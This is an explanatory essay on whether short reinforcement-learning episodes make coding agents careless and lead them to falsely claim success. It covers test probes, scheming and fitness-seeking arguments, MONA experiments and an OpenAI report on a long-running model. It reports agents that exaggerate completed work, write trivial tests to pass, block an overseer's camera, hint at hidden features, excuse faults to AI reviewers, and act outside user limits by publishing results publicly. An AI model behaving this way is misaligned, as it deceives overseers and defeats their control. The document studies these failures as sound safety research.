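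Reinforcement learning can produce this kind of familiarity. In *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model scored between 28.6 and 36.1 in Claude Code, depending on which of four scaffolds it was trained in. Training across many scaffolds gave 37.2, only slightly above the best of the four. A developer should therefore repeat the test in several new scaffolds, since a single one might resemble the scaffold used to train one of the models.

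The third check concerns ability. Suppose both models falsely claim success in exactly half of their failures, on every task. The invented rates would then imply these failure rates:

| Training | Failed task 1 | Failed task 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Single tasks | 40% | 90% |
| Linked tasks | 36% | 50% |

On these numbers, linked training made the model better at late tasks but no more honest about its failures. A developer can check whether greater ability explains a drop in false claims by counting them as a share of failures, or by matching the models' success rates. If the linked model still made fewer false claims, greater ability would be a less likely explanation.

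Matching the models on success can also hide a real effect. If linked training taught the model to check its work, that checking might be why it failed less often, and matching on success would remove the change the developer was looking for. It's safer to match the models on separate single tasks and count how often each one runs a useful check.

Qin and colleagues made a similar adjustment when they compared agents that kept their state with agents that started afresh. They matched the number of solutions each agent had tried and excluded the time before its first valid solution. Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 still had a clear advantage from keeping its state, and this advantage disappeared when they also subtracted the score of the first solution. Most of the benefit therefore came from finding a first valid solution sooner or finding a better one, not from searching better afterwards. But a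 better first solution may be part of what an agent gains from experience, so subtracting its score could remove a real benefit.

### Cheaper probes

Some tests need no new training. The simplest is to ask the agent whether it completed all the instructions. In a post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt reports that his agents usually said immediately that they hadn't, but he is unsure whether they could readily access that knowledge while they worked.

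The question can also prompt the answer, because people seldom ask it when they are satisfied. Researchers should therefore ask it after complete jobs too. Suppose an agent admits to missing work after 90 per cent of incomplete jobs, but also after 70 per cent of complete ones. If half of all jobs are incomplete, an admission raises the chance that something is missing only to

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7) ≈ 56%

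An agent's response to a fault may also depend on who points it out. Greenblatt found that agents responded much more readily to a hint from a human user than to a problem reported by an AI reviewer, which they often tried to excuse. Researchers could present the same evidence of a fault as coming from a user in some runs and from a reviewer in others. If the agent admitted the fault only to the user, inability to recognise it would be a poor explanation for the agent's failure to admit it to the reviewer.

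A second probe changes the budget the agent is told it has, while its real limits and the task stay the same. If an agent works longer when told that it has 10 million tokens instead of 200,000, the stated budget affects when it stops. But a budget is also a sign of how much effort the user wants, so an agent that does less work on a small budget may be following a reasonable instruction, whether or not it was penalized for overruns in training.

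The third probe varies the signs that an episode is ending. Researchers could give an agent ten linked tasks and require a submit command, like the one that ends many training episodes, after every task in some runs but only after the tenth in others. They could also tell the agent that another agent will continue from its files, or announce the last task at different points in the series. If the agent checked the same work less whenever it expected the episode to end, that would be consistent with a habit learned from bounded episodes.

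A person might also take less care with code that nobody will use again, so the announcement would have to leave the value of the work unchanged. For example, it could tell the agent that its session is ending but the company will keep using the program for years. Even then, a drop in care wouldn't show whether the habit came from short episodes or from lenient grading of final submissions, since both tie the reward to the same moment.

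## Should training episodes be made longer?

If careless work turned out to come from the way episodes end, developers could try making episodes longer. An agent that still had to work in the same codebase a month later would lose reward for its own bad patches. Training on linked tasks has already raised agents' success on later tasks. The objection is that an agent scored on a month of consequences also learns to plan a month ahead for its score, and some plans that raise the score are dishonest.

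A longer episode could encourage or discourage faking. Suppose an agent can do a piece of research honestly, which scores 0.6 on average, or fake the result, which scores 1 if nobody notices before scoring and 0 otherwise. If scoring comes at the end of the day and reviewers have caught 20 per cent of fakes by then, faking averages 0.8, more than honest work. If scoring comes after a month and colleagues have found 70 per cent of fakes by then, faking averages 0.3, less than honest work.

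But the agent is also at work during that month. If it can hide its fakes so well that colleagues find only 30 per cent, faking averages 0.7 and is again the better-rewarded choice. The month-long episode can then reward both faking and successfully hiding the fake afterwards, which the one-day episode gave the agent no reason to do.

### Goals inside and beyond the episode

Joe Carlsmith discusses episode length in *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether models might scheme, meaning behave well in training in order to gain power later. A schemer needs a beyond-episode goal, which is a goal about something that happens after the episode. Carlsmith defines the episode as the whole span over which training can directly punish a model for ignoring the consequences of its actions, so his episode is as long as the training horizon.

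A beyond-episode goal concerns outcomes after the training episode ends. Having power in ten years is such a goal, while getting a high score on the current task is not. Beyond-episode goals can be harmless or even useful. For example, an agent trained on single bug fixes might aim to keep its code readable for next year's maintainers, though it might also write readable code merely out of habit.

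Training on month-long episodes doesn't directly push a model to care about what happens years later, because no update can depend on it. A model that cares about the distant future scores worse if it gives up reward this month for that future, but it can avoid this by deliberately seeking reward during training. Carlsmith points out that this argument applies equally to five-minute and month-long episodes.

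He still thinks longer episodes make beyond-episode goals somewhat more likely. A model trained on them gets more practice at reasoning about distant consequences and becomes better at predicting them, which a schemer would also need to do. He also has an intuition that a model trained to care about the next month or year is more likely to extend its concern indefinitely than one trained to care about the next five minutes, but he calls it very hazy and isn't sure how to justify it.

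Longer episodes could also be dangerous even if the model has no goals beyond the episode. A model whose only goal is reward within its month-long episode has an incentive to help seize control of the reward process if doing so would increase its reward before the month ends. These are theoretical arguments, and Carlsmith reports no experiment on episode length.

### Long-term goals from short episodes

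Short episodes can also produce beyond-episode goals. A company that wants a model to raise its profits over a year doesn't have time to run many year-long episodes. Carlsmith describes how the company could instead score short episodes by judging whether the model's behaviour will lead to higher profits later.

The model might then learn only to get the judge's approval. But if the training worked as intended, the model would pursue next year's profits even though every episode was short. How far ahead it planned would depend on the judge's forecasts, not on the length of the episode.

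Forecasts can also be less informative than results. A judge might correctly predict that a plan will make the company successful in three years but miss the harm it would do to other people. A reward based on the actual results could account for that harm. With forecasts alone, the developer has more trouble telling which long-term goal the model is learning, and Carlsmith thinks this raises the risk of accidentally instilling a dangerous one.

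### Training on real deployments

Companies may soon have a commercial reason to train agents on long, real jobs. In Greenblatt's post for Redwood Research, an appendix written mostly by Alex Mallen says that training in the environments where agents are deployed could reduce the overselling and cheating that make them less useful. It also warns that such training could make apparent-success-seeking less short-sighted. An agent might come to care whether anyone ever discovers its shortcuts, or whether it can tamper with the code that trains it.

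Real jobs also make inoculation prompting harder to use. With this safeguard, developers tell a model during training that it may exploit the grader, so that exploiting it doesn't teach the model to disobey. Ideally, they would rerun a real job with this instruction added, but some real-world actions can't be undone. Training on the original record with the instruction added afterwards probably works less well.

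Mallen develops the warning in Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*. Fitness-seeking is his term for a family of misaligned motivations centred on doing well in training and evaluation. A fitness-seeker might, for example, want a high reward on its current episode or want developers to keep deploying it.

Mallen considers most fitness-seekers safer than schemers because developers can often satisfy them with few resources and they usually care about a short period. An agent that wants reward only for its current episode has no direct reason to cover up what another agent did, or what it did in an earlier episode. If the episode contains only a few actions, the agent also has little chance of seizing control.

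Longer training horizons weaken this protection. If developers reward each action by its estimated contribution to the success of a whole deployment, the agent may treat the deployment as a single episode and use early actions to prepare for or conceal later ones. Mallen suggests giving fitness-seekers smaller tasks, though he expects this to make them worse at working together, much as bureaucracy slows a large organisation.

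He doesn't think short-sighted fitness-seekers are safe either. They try to do well only in ways that someone might check, so they produce work that looks good but isn't. He considers this perhaps the biggest drawback of fitness-seeking, and it would be especially harmful if developers relied on such models for safety research. He also worries that fitness-seekers could acquire more ambitious goals during deployment, that outsiders could win them over with promises of reward, and that far more capable ones could take control to secure what they want.

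Rewarding long-term results could improve an agent's work, because more of the work's faults would affect the reward. Mallen proposes using a chain of forecasts to get part of this benefit without long episodes. For example, a judge could forecast each week how easy a program will be to maintain in a year, and the agent's reward for one week's work could depend on the following week's forecast. He would still not make most incentives long-term, because an agent that learned to game them might do more damage.

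He calls the analysis in his post speculative. It draws on cheating seen in current models, but he reports no experiment in which longer episodes made a model's goals more far-sighted.

### Short-sighted learning with a far-sighted overseer

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose a compromise called myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA). The agent learns only from the reward for its current step, but that reward includes an overseer's opinion of how useful the step will be later.

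Ordinary reinforcement learning favours actions that raise the total of present and future rewards. MONA favours actions that raise

r_i^I + r_i^A

Here r_i^I is the immediate reward for step i, and r_i^A is the overseer's approval of that step. The overseer can think as far ahead as it likes, but it mustn't base its approval on what happened after the step. If the agent sets up a trick that earns reward at the next step, that reward doesn't make the set-up more likely in future.

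In one experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash first wrote tests for a small programming problem, then wrote code to solve it. Another model scored the tests for correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The code's score depended mainly on the share of the agent's own tests that the code passed, and it counted ten times as much as the tests' score.

Suppose simple tests and thorough tests both score 0.9 for correctness, but the agent's code passes all the simple ones and 70 per cent of the thorough ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the test-writing step with 0.09 + 1 = 1.09 for simple tests and 0.09 + 0.7 = 0.79 for thorough ones. MONA credits it with 0.09 in both cases, so the agent has no reason to make its tests easier.

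Agents trained the ordinary way learned to write tests that were trivial to pass. They earned high rewards, but their code did badly on separate, high-quality tests. MONA agents earned lower rewards but wrote better code. Both groups received the same feedback and tried writing such tests during training, but only the ordinarily trained agents learned to do it. The result held across ten training runs per method. However, the starting point was artificial, because the researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement.

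Farquhar and colleagues also varied how far ahead an agent optimised. With a horizon of M steps, training counts the environment's rewards over the next M steps and uses the overseer's approval for everything after that. In a simple grid game, an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole in view of a camera, but it could block the camera and get reward for pushing in two. Agents with longer horizons were more likely to learn to block the camera. But when the overseer's foresight was poor, agents needed a longer horizon to do the task well.

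This is experimental evidence that a longer training horizon can encourage cheating, but the grid game didn't involve a language model. The two language-model experiments had only two steps per episode.

### What MONA gives up

MONA agents don't learn good strategies if the overseer fails to recognise them as good. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game between AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, and the champion Lee Sedol. Experts first thought the move was a blunder and later recognised it as brilliant, so an overseer would probably not have approved of it in advance.

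For coding agents, the same limit applies to faults the overseer doesn't foresee, such as the missing currency in the shop's software. Training could penalise that mistake if the episode were long enough to include the shop's expansion abroad.

| Training | Later fault that the overseer foresees | Later fault that nobody foresees | Trick over several steps that nobody foresees |
|---|---|---|---|
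| Short episodes, graded by tests alone | No penalty | No penalty | Rewarded if it pays off before the episode ends |
| Long episodes, graded by tests alone | Penalty if it lowers a later score | Penalty if it lowers a later score | Rewarded if it pays off before the episode ends, which allows longer tricks |
| MONA | Penalty | No penalty | No reward for setting it up |

Long episodes therefore help and harm for the same reason, which is that the agent can learn from consequences nobody predicted.

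Letting the overseer see how the work turned out would catch more faults, but it can also undo MONA's protection. In the second language-model experiment, an agent rewrote loan applications to leave out the applicant's nationality, then used the rewritten text to decide on each loan. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer. Agents trained the ordinary way learned to hint at nationality, for example by describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. MONA agents did not learn to do this, except when the overseer based its approval on the decision a fixed model later made.

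MONA also does nothing about cheating that takes a single step. A coding agent can hard-code the answers that its tests expect, or end a job with a report that exaggerates what it did. If the overseer believes the report, MONA rewards it just as an ordinary grader would. Preventing premature claims of completion therefore still requires better grading. Farquhar and colleagues developed MONA for future models whose plans people can't reliably evaluate. They don't recommend it for today's systems, where they think developers should improve monitoring first.

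*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), a follow-up, used the grid game again instead of testing language-model agents. It replaced the perfect overseer with one that learned from examples, as a real overseer would have to.

| Training | Cheated | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with a perfect overseer | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned overseer | 0% | 11.9% |

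The first two rows come from data the original team released, and the third from a small pilot. Heath attributes the pilot's low success rate to too little training, since it had 1,536 training steps and the original experiments had about a million. An agent that seldom completes the task may also have had little chance to discover the cheat, so the zero in the last row is weak evidence that learned overseers are safe.

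Neither paper tested MONA on an agent that works for hours. A developer could try it on a series of linked coding tasks. A reviewer would score each patch for its likely effect on later work, and the patch's reward would not depend on how that work turned out. Comparing this agent with one trained on reward from the whole series would show how many later faults the reviewer missed, and whether the second agent had learned to hide any of its own faults.

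### Persistence in a long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described problems with a model designed to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models would stop and return to the user when they ran into a restriction, but this one often kept trying and sometimes acted outside its limits. In one test, its user told it to post its results only on Slack, but it also published them on a public site, following the benchmark's instructions.

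OpenAI's existing evaluations had missed this kind of behaviour. The company paused internal access, built new evaluations from the incidents, and added a monitor that reviews each job as a whole, because a series of acceptable steps can lead to an unacceptable result. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and it judged the ones they missed low in severity. It then restored limited access and, several weeks later, reported no serious new cases of the model getting around its safeguards.

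The post has some evidence for both sides of the dispute over longer episodes. A model built for long jobs was more persistent in pursuing goals its user hadn't approved, which is the kind of behaviour critics of longer episodes fear. But OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training the model to remember them kept it aligned for longer. That is a benefit of training for long work, though the finding fits the context explanation at least as well as the short-episode one.

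These are observations of a real language-model agent, but OpenAI gives no failure rates and doesn't say how long the training episodes were. The persistence could have come from longer episodes, from greater ability, or from rewards for solving very hard problems. OpenAI could test whether episode length was responsible by training matched copies of the model on short and long episodes, as in the worked example, and counting how often each copy tries to get past a restriction when it could stop and ask.
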